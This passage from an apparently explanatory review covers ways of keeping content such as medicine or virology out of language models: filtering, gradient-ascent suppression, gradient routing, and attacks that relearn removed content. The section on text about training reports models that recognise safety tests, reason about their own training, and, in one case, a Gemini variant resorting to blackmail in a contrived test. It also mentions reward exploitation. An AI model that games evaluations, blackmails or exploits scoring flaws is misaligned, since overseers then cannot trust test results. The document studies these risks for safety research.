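The deleted documents can also serve as negative examples. O'Brien and colleagues tried a version of this by adding false biology to the final training stage, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge would be to fill. This did not improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the target questions, perhaps because even false biology text made them more attuned to the subject.

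Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a simpler method. They removed the fifth of the corpus that a classifier had ranked as most medical and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on some of the most medical documents with the sign of the update reversed:

w′ = w + c · η · ∇L(w)

Adding the gradient instead of subtracting it, which is called gradient ascent, makes the medical text less probable. Researchers had already used this method to make finished models forget things, but it often weakened the models' general abilities. Glarou and Jaggi applied it throughout pretraining, so that ordinary training could keep repairing the damage to other subjects. The constant c sets the strength of the ascent and was 5 in most of their runs, but 3 for the largest model.

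They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed articles and counted how many tokens it took to match an unfiltered model's loss on unseen PubMed text. The table shows the results for models with 1.03 billion weights. The middle columns show how much worse each model did on medical and biology questions before fine-tuning, measured by its loss on the correct answer.

| Method | Added loss, medical questions | Added loss, biology questions | PubMed tokens needed to catch up |
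|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

With suppression, relearning took about 20 times as much training as with document filtering alone and 9 times as much as with token filtering. The advantage over document filtering grew with model size, as it was only about threefold at 113 million weights, but the largest model used different settings, so the comparison is slightly uneven. RMU again looked strong before the attack but added little to the training needed for relearning.

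Training programs usually keep running averages of past gradients to smooth the updates. In the smallest model, the loss on biology text rose by about 26 when the ordinary and reversed steps shared these averages, but by only 0.57 when each kind of step had its own, and the model trained with shared averages was no harder to fine-tune.

The absolute numbers are small, as 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data. The relative advantage also depends on the measure. After further fine-tuning, the suppressed model still scored lower on medical questions than the document-filtered model, but it matched the token-filtered one.

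Suppression also means the developer can no longer claim that medical documents were excluded from training, because the training program now uses them on purpose. The weights depend on those documents, even though each update pushed against learning them. The developer would be giving up a claim about the corpus in exchange for better evidence that the finished model is slow to learn medicine.

### The cost to neighbouring knowledge

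Every filter that misses little will also delete text it should have kept. In the earlier example, 0.1 percent of the corpus is medical and the filter catches 99 percent of it. If the filter discards 8.42 percent of the corpus, as O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist did in the main stage, only about 1.2 percent of the discarded text is medical. The rest may include veterinary guides, sports science and a lot of ordinary biology.

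The damage can be small. Using the blocklist alone lowered the MMLU score of O'Brien and colleagues' model by 1.7 points, and adding the classifier in the final stage recovered nearly all of that. But broad exam scores can hide losses in fields close to the removed content, so Rathi and Radford tested biology separately, as did Glarou and Jaggi.

In Glarou and Jaggi's results, document filtering raised loss on biology questions about a third as much as on medical ones. Token filtering raised both losses more, in almost the same ratio. Suppression was the most selective method, raising loss on biology questions about a seventh as much as on medical ones. Rathi and Radford reported a clear advantage for token filtering over document filtering, which these results do not show. The two experiments do not directly contradict each other, because they used different classifiers and matched the filters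 differently, but the benefit of filtering tokens may depend on the quality of the labels.

Some trade-off is unavoidable where subjects overlap. A filter meant to remove medicine must either keep a biology textbook's passage on insulin, which lets in some medicine, or remove it, which means the model learns less about the pancreas. Even with a better classifier, the developer has to decide which outcome to accept.

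### Clean labels and a cheap reversal

Protein databases avoid much of this labelling problem because they record which organism each protein comes from. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, used these records to train models with and without viral proteins in the data. The models, which had between 8 million and 3 billion weights, treat a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learn by predicting hidden letters. The broadest filter removed viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 percent of the database entries.

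Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left them about as good at others, and as in the language-model studies, the gap grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. This cost the most for the largest model, between 47 and 79 dollars of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data.

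The labels came from a database, so filter errors are unlikely to explain how easily the models recovered. A developer could remove every medical document and still find that its model learned medicine quickly from new ones.

The study was limited to one family of models, and the researchers trained each model only once. Their cost estimate excludes the work of finding and preparing the data. They consider this omission reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant data is public. They also measured performance on prediction tasks rather than the ability to cause harm.

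### Why the results look so different

Much of the apparent conflict between "resists 300 million tokens" and "undone for 80 dollars" comes from the units. A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For O'Brien and colleagues' attack, this gives 6 × 6.86 billion × 305 million, or about 12.6 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations. The largest protein model needed between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs. The table uses the same estimate for Glarou and Jaggi's results.

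| Study and method | Weights | What the researchers measured | Result of fine-tuning | ExaFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | 6.9 billion | Accuracy on biology questions | Resisted 305 million tokens | 12.6 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, filtering | 3 billion | Loss on viral proteins | Caught up within 1.4 billion tokens | 14–24 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filtering | 1.03 billion | Loss on PubMed text | Caught up after 0.10 million tokens | 0.0006 |
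| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1.03 billion | Loss on PubMed text | Caught up after 2.09 million tokens | 0.013 |

The attack that the filtered language model resisted was therefore slightly smaller than the one that undid the filtering in the protein model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack on the language model costs about 50 dollars. They treat 305 million tokens as enough to recover the lost ability, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say their models withstood that amount. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, full recovery would have cost more than 50 dollars, but nobody knows how much more.

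The gap between the two sets of language models is the larger puzzle. One filtered model resisted 305 million tokens of further training, while another caught up after 100,000, about the length of a novel. No study has changed one factor at a time to find out why, so the explanations below are conjectures.

The choice of measure probably explains much of it. Loss on PubMed text is an average over every token, including phrases such as "statistically significant" and the standard order of a research abstract. A model can learn these from a few dozen articles and lower its loss considerably without learning which drug treats which disease. Answering an exam question usually requires one specific fact. Suppression kept its lead over token filtering on PubMed text but lost it on medical questions, which also suggests that the two measures reflect different kinds of learning.

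How closely the fine-tuning data matches the test may matter for a similar reason. Glarou and Jaggi trained and tested on PubMed, and Maiwald and colleagues tested their models on the same kind of sequences they used for fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained on research papers but tested with questions, so their models had to apply what they learned in a different format. An attacker who fine-tuned on a large set of well-written questions and answers might do better than O'Brien and colleagues did.

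The difference in model size could contribute, but it seems too small to explain everything. O'Brien and colleagues' model was about seven times as large as Glarou and Jaggi's, while the token counts differ by a factor of about 3,000. The evidence on the effect of size is also mixed. In the protein study, larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, and Maiwald and colleagues note that this is contrary to what Rathi and Radford found for language models.

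The type of content may also matter. Proteins from different organisms obey the same chemistry, so a model trained on the rest of nature might already have most of what it needs to learn about viruses, whereas the dose of a particular drug has to appear in the training data. However, when Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families, the model got worse mostly on those families, so it evidently learned little about them from the remaining ones.

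Finally, in both studies where the filtered model caught up, the unfiltered model it had to match was not very good. The protein models belong to a family that does relatively poorly on viral proteins, and Glarou and Jaggi's models were so small that the researchers avoided scoring them by accuracy, which can stay near chance at that size. A filtered model that matches a weak unfiltered one may still fail a medical exam, so the 100,000 tokens and the 80 dollars are poor guides to how many tokens or how much money it would take to make a filtered model good at medicine.

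## How a model can acquire content that was removed from its data

Fine-tuning on the missing text can put removed content back, as the protein experiments showed, but the content can also return without any such training. That undermines a tempting argument. A developer who has filtered medicine out of a corpus might reason like this:

1. The filter removed every text that states the target content.
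2. A model cannot learn content from texts that do not state it.
3. A model can use only the content it learned in training.
4. So the filtered model cannot have or use the target content.

A filter with a recall of 98 or 99 percent misses some of the targeted content in any large corpus, so premise 1 is false. The argument would fail even with a perfect filter, because premise 2 is also false. Models can infer facts from texts that only hint at them, and they can pick up preferences from text that contains no readable hint. Premise 3 does not account for content supplied in the model's context.

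### Inferring what no document states

A model can sometimes combine hints from many training documents into a fact that none of them states. Researchers call this *out-of-context reasoning*, because the model relies on what it learned in training and does not have the hints in its context when it answers. The standard demonstration is *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024), which fine-tuned a language model on distances between well-known cities and a city identified only by a code number. The model could then say that the coded city was Paris and answer further questions that depended on knowing this. The prompt contained no distances, and the model did not write out any intermediate steps.

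Each of those statements alone places the city somewhere on a large circle. Three such circles usually meet at a single point, so the documents together identified the city. A filter for the word "Paris" would have passed all of them, and so would a classifier that judged each document separately. A model could infer medical facts that were removed from its data in the same way. An airline's rules might let passengers carry a certain drug in a cool bag, a novel might have a character who injects it before every meal, and a cookery column might warn people who take it not to skip lunch. A model also trained on a biology textbook could make a reasonable guess at what the drug does.

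A model can also infer facts about itself. Researchers fine-tuned a chat model on multiple-choice questions where the given answer was always the riskier option. The word "risk" appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning data, yet the model afterwards described itself as risk-seeking.

Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with more complicated patterns. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which today's models far surpass, so those failures are weak evidence about current systems. A more lasting limitation is that the model already knew a great deal about Paris, including its location, and only had to attach a new label to it. A model that had never read about Paris might work out that some city lies at that point, but it could not learn the city's name from the distances.

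Just as an output cannot carry more information about a text than the activations behind it, weights cannot carry more about a subject than the data behind them. Let C now be the removed content, D everything the model trained on after filtering, and W the trained weights. If the content can influence the weights only through the training data, then

I(C; W) ≤ I(C; D)

A better learner can extract more of the information that the remaining data carries about the removed content, but it cannot extract more than is there. Biology textbooks contain plenty of information about why a lack of insulin raises blood sugar, but almost none about a drug's brand name or how many patients improved in a particular trial. Stronger reasoning therefore weakens exclusion a good deal for mechanisms and general principles, and much less for facts that could easily have been different.

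The available measurements do not suggest that larger models acquire filtered content more easily. Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medicine was more effective in larger models, and Roland and colleagues found the same trend for virology in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. But both studies compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one, so a large filtered model could have learned more medicine than a small one and still be further behind its unfiltered counterpart. The models were also small. Current systems that reason at length before answering are far more capable, and one that had not learned how a drug works might derive it from biochemistry while answering.

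### Supplying the content at the moment of use

A simpler way to get removed content back is to put it in the prompt, as *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes. The model then behaves as if it had never lost the content. The paper concludes that even perfect removal would not control what a model does, and that developers also need to filter content while the model is running. The paper is about unlearning, but its argument applies equally to data filtering because it assumes only that the weights lack the content.

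O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their filtered models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of the biology papers behind the WMDP benchmark. They asked for questions that an expert could answer unaided, and that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract. In the "closed-book" version of the test, the models saw only the question, and in the "open-book" version they also saw the abstract. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well on the open-book version.

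The result is unsurprising, because the researchers wrote the questions so that a non-expert could find the answers in the abstract. A language model with 6.9 billion weights can probably do the same, so its score reflects reading comprehension more than knowledge of virology. Still, the result refutes any developer's claim that a filtered model cannot answer questions about the removed subject. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models were less likely to answer correctly, even with the abstract in the prompt. But no defence the researchers tried, including this one, withstood fine-tuning combined with the open-book prompt.

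O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage with a search tool could simply read it, so the model adds little to the risk of misuse. That seems right for a user who pastes in a drug leaflet and asks for the maximum dose.

The reply is weaker when the model does work that the user could not do. A user may not know which passage matters, or may be unable to combine forty papers that each give part of a procedure. An AI agent with a search tool can look for the papers itself. The open-book test cannot measure how much this helps, because the researchers put the right abstract in the prompt.

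Even so, the missing content has to enter through the context, where the developer of a closed model can watch for it. According to a reply published with Roland and colleagues' summary of their work, an advanced model given enormous amounts of virology might derive instructions for a weapon, but the developer could flag that material before the model answered. The user would also have to pay for the computing needed to process it, perhaps millions of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could also control who gets the missing content by giving only trusted users access to a database on the removed subject. A hospital's version of a filtered model could then consult medical references that the public version could not.

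Neither option helps with an open-weight model. Whoever runs it decides what goes into the context, and no developer is watching.

### Signals that no reader could find

In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a trait from data in which even an inspector who knows what to look for may find no sign of it. One model, the teacher, generates text that never mentions the trait, and a second model, the student, acquires the trait by training on that text. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any explicit reference to the animal, but students trained on the numbers still came to prefer it.

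Their explanation relies on the teacher and student having started from the same weights. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why that would help. Call the shared starting weights w₀, and suppose that acquiring the preference moved the teacher to w₀ + d, where d is a small change. On any text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·d, where J records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by η·Jᵀ·J·d. Comparing the direction of this step with the teacher's original change gives

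d · (η·Jᵀ·J·d) = η·‖J·d‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and whenever their outputs differ, the student moves partly towards that change. The calculation doesn't depend on what the text is about. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, including the part of the change that produced the preference.

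The calculation does not guarantee this for a student that started from different weights, and Cloud and colleagues did not find transfer between independently initialised models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that training on the output of another company's model is still not entirely safe. They worked mainly with Pythia, a family of small open models whose makers released versions with different starting weights and different orderings of the training data. They measured the probability that each student trained on a biased teacher's numbers gave to the target animal, and compared it with the probability given by control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

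| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

In every row, far more students beat all the controls than would be expected by chance. But the effect between unrelated models is usually small, and the medians include only students that beat every control, so they overstate the typical student's gain. Tang and colleagues add that their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

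They also tested which feature of the numbers carries the preference. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then built new sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. Pythia students trained on the new sequences still showed 40 to 92 percent of the original effect, and OLMo students showed 5 to 36 percent. No filter that reads documents one by one could catch this, because each sequence is random and the signal exists only in the frequencies across thousands of them.

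A text filter can also miss information that is not in the text. In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student continued ordinary documents and trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. The researchers screened the text for the target animal, a bear, but the teacher still supplied a probability for "bear" at every position. When they also removed animal names from the training loss, the transfer fell sharply. Some transfer remained when teacher and student came from the same model, although some of the tokens left in the loss may have been related to animals. With this kind of training, pairs from the same model did not consistently show more transfer than unrelated pairs.

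Something similar may happen in commercial models. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined a version of Google's Gemini that had been fine-tuned on example answers but not trained further. It was sometimes confused about the date, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They traced both behaviours largely to the teacher model that wrote the example answers. Having a different teacher answer certain small sets of prompts removed the behaviours, but deleting those prompts did not. Subliminal learning is one of seven explanations they consider, and they do not know which features of the data are responsible.

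In a preliminary experiment, Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, shifted a model's preference without any teacher. They trained models on lists of uniformly random numbers and estimated how much each number pushed the model towards naming a given animal, such as an elephant, as its favourite. They then retrained the original model with some of the numbers masked from the loss, and its answer changed. Rathi and Radford used the same kind of masking to filter out medical content, so what a filter omits can itself teach a model something. But a medical filter's omissions would not be selected for their effect on an unrelated preference, so a large accidental effect seems unlikely.

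So far researchers have shown that such signals can transmit traits, but not bodies of fact. Tang and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and colours. Gemini's confusion about the date is closer to a fact, but it is a single mistaken assumption that subliminal learning may not have caused. These traits also contain very little information. Picking one animal out of 32 takes five bits, and Tang and colleagues used thousands of number sequences to transmit a preference of roughly that size. A table of drug doses would take many thousands of bits. A developer who trains a filtered model on another model's answers has reason to worry that the filtered model will pick up a tendency to give medical advice, but there is no evidence that it would learn pharmacology from lists of numbers.

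### A hard case: text about training and testing

Medicine exists independently of language models, so a developer can remove documents about it without changing the training process. Information about how developers train and test models is harder to exclude, because the model still encounters the training and the tests directly after documents about them are removed.

Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes that when AI companies pretrain a model that might be dangerous, they filter out text describing the particular environments they train models in, the tests they run and the methods they use to oversee models. The concern is *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how its developers will grade or train it as well as the task itself. A model that recognised a safety test could behave well only during the test. Cam cites a report by Apollo,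 which tests models for deceptive behaviour, that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 spontaneously reasoned about how training on its actions might affect its future behaviour. Cam also cites Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, which reasoned in detail about how the training method GRPO reinforces some behaviours over others.

A model may be able to work this out without reading about it, and there is evidence that training encourages such reasoning. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about the wider situation as they went through reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, even though that stage was meant to improve their capabilities. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher described a small training run intended to stop models from scheming, or covertly working against their developers' wishes. The team had left out every example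 in which the model showed awareness of being tested, but that awareness still rose during training.

These models had presumably read about evaluations during pretraining, so the experiments do not show that a model could develop the idea of an evaluation without reading about it. A model probably could develop a rough version, because training tasks are often artificial and have answers that a program can check. The risk-seeking model also shows that a model can describe a tendency it acquired in training without having read a description of that tendency.

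The details would be much harder to infer. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times, gives each answer a reward r, and computes

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where Aᵢ is positive if answer i scored above the average for its group. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. While the model is writing one answer, its context normally includes neither the other answers nor any of the rewards. A model that has read a description of GRPO can reason about the comparison, but one that has not would have to single it out from many methods that could have produced similar behaviour. An evaluation that the model has not yet taken gives it even less to go on. Since Cam's proposal is aimed at such specifics, a model's ability to infer the general picture is a weaker objection than it first appears.

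What a model reads in its context is a bigger problem for the proposal. An agent with web access could read the same articles that the filter removed, and a model that helps engineers write training code would see the details while doing that work. Cam claims only that filtering may help developers catch failures in the short term, and acknowledges that the case relies heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Geodesic, the group with which Cam developed the idea, is running experiments.

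Removing this information could also have drawbacks. A model might learn during training to get rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. If its training data didn't cover how people regard that behaviour, it might draw worse conclusions about what its developers want. It would also be less useful for research on AI safety, which several companies hope to hand over partly to AI systems. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023), an earlier essay with a broader version of the proposal, suggests that developers could preserve this usefulness by training the model without the information, checking that it is safe, and only then fine-tuning it on safety research. But the model they went on to use would then have information about how its developers test it that it lacked during the safety checks.

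## Confining content to parts of the network that can be deleted

A medical document that a data filter misses can change any weight in the network. A developer could instead leave medical text in the corpus and restrict which weights it can change. After training, the developer would delete those weights, ideally removing the model's medical knowledge. This method comes closest to a hard-coded restriction on learning, because the training program applies a written rule to every update. But the rule depends on labels, and nobody can tell from the rule alone how much medical knowledge the remaining weights hold.

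### A mask on each update

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the technique. In simplified form, it adds a mask to the usual update:

w′ = w − η · m(x) ⊙ ∇L(w)

The mask m(x) contains one number for each weight, and the label on the text x determines which mask the program uses. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. A 1 lets a weight learn from the text and a 0 prevents it from doing so, so a mask of all 1s gives ordinary training.

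Suppose a network has four weights, the developer reserves w₃ and w₄ for medicine, and the learning rate is 0.1. The program trains the network first on "Insulin lowers blood sugar", labeled "medical", and then on "The train leaves at noon", labeled "ordinary".

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Gradient from the insulin sentence | 2 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
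| Weights after the update, mask (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient from the train sentence | −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Weights after the update, mask (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Weights after deletion | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The mask stopped the insulin sentence from moving w₁ to 0.30 and w₂ to −0.10, so the sentence changed only the two weights that the developer later deleted.

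Even here the separation may be incomplete. The gradient from the train sentence depends on the network's prediction. If w₃ and w₄ contributed to that prediction, their new values affected the gradient for w₁ and w₂, so the insulin sentence had a small, indirect effect on weights it was not allowed to change. A developer can prevent this by switching off the medical weights whenever the model trains on ordinary text.

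### Routing a few words

In their main test on language models, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories. The target content was the roughly one-fifth of stories that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. They added extra neurons, routed selected words from the target stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. When every target story had a label, filtering those stories out of the training data was harder to reverse by fine-tuning than routing was. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the target content than filtering did, but it made the model worse at other stories.

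Cloud and colleagues use what they call *absorption* to explain how routing could beat filtering with the same labels. An unlabelled forest story passes the filter and can change any weight. With routing, the labelled stories first make the reserved neurons useful for predicting text about forests. Those neurons then help predict the unlabelled stories too, leaving less error for the other weights to learn from. In another model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single position in the activations, and that position also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

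The results were less clear in their largest test, where they routed 20 words and word fragments, including "virus" and "vaccine", to reserved neurons in a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers from the WMDP collection and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at first the damage was not specific to virology. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and retrained it on two samples from the biology collection. The remaining increases in loss were 0.18 for biology and 0.03 for web text. Deleting the neurons evidently removed some virology, but this is far from showing that none was left.

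### Tolerating wrong labels

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. The 2024 method blocked gradients as they passed back through the activations, which disturbed learning elsewhere in the network and still let target text change some shared weights. Selective Gradient Masking computes the whole gradient first, then sets it to zero for every weight that the text is not allowed to change, as in the four-weight example.

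They also sort the training text into three groups instead of two. Text with a confident "target" label changes only the reserved weights. For text with a confident "ordinary" label, the program switches off the reserved weights, which closes the indirect path. The remaining text trains the whole network, and the researchers rely on absorption to draw any target content in it towards the reserved weights.

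To measure how well this works, they trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target content, and deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. They then worked out how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to read to predict Spanish equally well:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

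In one run, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of the second number to the first, called leakage, was about 0.007. With data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though all of them were tiny.

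If the same rate held for medicine, training on the 5.5 million medical tokens that a 99 percent filter missed in the earlier example would teach the common weights only as much as training on about 37,000 tokens normally would. That estimate is optimistic because medicine and biology share much of their vocabulary. Spanish differs from English in almost every word, so a network can easily process the two languages separately.

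The second experiment was closer to the medical case. The researchers trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. Biology was the target content, and Wikipedia's own topic classifier provided the labels. They compared Selective Gradient Masking with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model.

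| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original corpus had 3.7 billion tokens, of which 3.7 percent, or about 137 million, were biology. Relearning after masking therefore took about two thirds as much biology text as the unfiltered model was trained on, while relearning after RMU took about a tenth as much.

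The masked model may resist the attack partly because it is slightly worse at everything. Shilov and colleagues repeated the attack on filtered models that they had stopped training early, so that all the models began with the same loss on general articles. Masking then did about as well as the weak filter. The masked model's biology loss also fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's. The researchers take this as a sign that the deletion removed some of the biology only superficially.

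With this method, a developer could keep the full model, with nothing deleted, for trusted users such as hospitals. In the default settings, however, the full model was also poor at biology, doing only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15 percent of the compute. Letting biology text change more of the shared weights raised this to 70 percent, but deletion then removed less biology knowledge than filtering did.

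### One module for each subject

Roland and colleagues built the most developed version, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), for this kind of selective access. They add a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of the network. A GRAM layer turns its input h into

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

where E₁ is the common part of the layer, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. While the model trains on virology, the virology module is on and always learns. Setting its m to 0 afterwards has the same effect as deleting it.

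Four subjects give 2⁴ = 16 combinations of modules, all from one training run. Filtering would need 16 runs to produce the same range. The main experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Turning on all four modules together did not make the model worse at virology, even though it had never trained with all of them on.

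The *compute ratio* is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss as the model being scored. A ratio of 1 means no loss of ability, and 0.5 means the model does as well as the ordinary one did halfway through training. The table shows the ratios from a smaller experiment on children's stories, in which the target content was four story topics. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be maximally uncertain about the target text.

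| Method | Other topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM therefore came very close to the filtered reference models, before and after the attack. One removed topic was alien encounters. Given the opening of a story about a boy woken by a whirring sound, the model wrote about a small glowing alien when its alien module was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

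GRAM's results were also close to those of filtering in the 800-million-weight models and across seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger models again fell further behind an unfiltered model on the removed subjects, but Roland and colleagues note that these models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones. The researchers trained the two largest sizes only once each.

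A simpler method did equally well in most of these tests. The researchers trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and then trained a separate add-on for each subject using a common technique, LoRA. The add-ons interfered with one another when several were on at once, but GRAM's modules did not. GRAM also had a large advantage when the researchers removed half of the labels, scoring 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. But for a developer with reliable labels, LoRA has the advantage of never training the common weights on text with a medical label.

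All of this is preliminary. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, says that it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. Turning a GRAM model into an assistant requires more training, and the researchers do not know how to do this without eroding the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments on models with up to 32 billion weights, probably the largest so far, but they concern unwanted behaviour rather than bodies of knowledge.

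### Why deletion does not prove absence

Deleting the medical module doesn't show that the model has lost all its medical knowledge, because some may remain in the shared weights. Medical knowledge can get into those weights in several ways.

Wrong labels could weaken the confinement. The results on missing labels are encouraging, but in the GRAM test the unlabelled half was probably close to a random sample, unlike the texts that a real filter misses. If a classifier consistently missed patients' forum posts, the medical module would never train on labelled examples of that style, and absorption might be much weaker for those posts. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind as a question for future research.

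Target text can also change the common weights because the training rule allows it. According to Anthropic's summary, the common weights are frozen while the model learns from a restricted subject, but in the 800-million-weight models, the program froze them for only about half of those batches, chosen at random. When Roland and colleagues tested this setting on the children's stories, the ratio for removed topics was 0.69 if they always froze the common weights and 0.89 if they never did. After fine-tuning, the ratios rose to 0.78 and 0.97, so deletion achieved little without freezing. But always freezing the common weights also made the model worse at the topics it was supposed to keep, so they chose a setting in between. Shilov and colleagues made a similar exception in their Spanish experiment by letting Spanish text change the table that turns tokens into numbers.

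Some leakage occurs even without target text. With the common weights always frozen, the story model still predicted the removed topics as well as an ordinary model does 69 percent of the way through its training, because a story about aliens consists mostly of the same sentences as any other story. A filtered model has the same knowledge, so this is not a failure of the method. But where subjects overlap, a method can match filtering and still leave a model that predicts the removed content well.

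Routing might in principle do better than filtering here. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into codes and rebuild the images from them. When they trained it on only half of the digits, its codes also contained enough information to rebuild the other half accurately, since all digits consist of similar strokes. But when they trained on all ten digits and routed 0–4 to one half of the code and 5–9 to the other, a new decoder could not rebuild 0–4 from the half reserved for 5–9. Nobody has shown that routing can separate two overlapping subjects this completely in a language model. In the Wikipedia experiment, deleting biology set the model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment back by the equivalent of 38 percent of its training compute, compared with 7 percent for the weak filter.

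The rule must also apply from the start of training, because a mask stops new text from changing a weight but doesn't remove what the weight already holds. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move dangerous biology knowledge into removable parts of models that had already learned it. Deleting those parts left between 30.5 and 36.6 points of the WMDP-Bio score in the remaining weights, and removing them required a further clean-up step.

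Finally, the relearning tests for GRAM were mild. The attacker in the 800-million-weight experiment had about half a million tokens for each subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as much against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues call this attacker limited and expect that one with much more data or compute would recover part of the ability, as with filtered models.

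### Models that keep learning

A model that kept learning after release could relearn what the developer had deleted. According to the reply published with Roland and colleagues' summary, the same objection applies to data filtering, and making a model work out the content again is never worse than giving it the content. But the reply covers only content that a user supplies in the context, not a model whose weights keep changing.

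Keeping content out is harder when a model continues to learn from conversations after release. If the shared weights learned from every conversation, a few thousand users asking about their prescriptions would teach the model some medicine, even if the developer had already deleted the medical module. The developer could keep the routing rule running after release, confining what the model learns from medical conversations to a module that the developer regularly deletes. This would require a label for every conversation, and none of these studies has tried it.

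### What an inspector could check as code

An inspector could read the training program, which must list the reserved weights and any exceptions, such as the share of medical batches that may change the common weights. The inspector could also run the program on a batch labeled "medical" and compare the common weights before and after. If the rule allows no exceptions and the program works, they will be identical.

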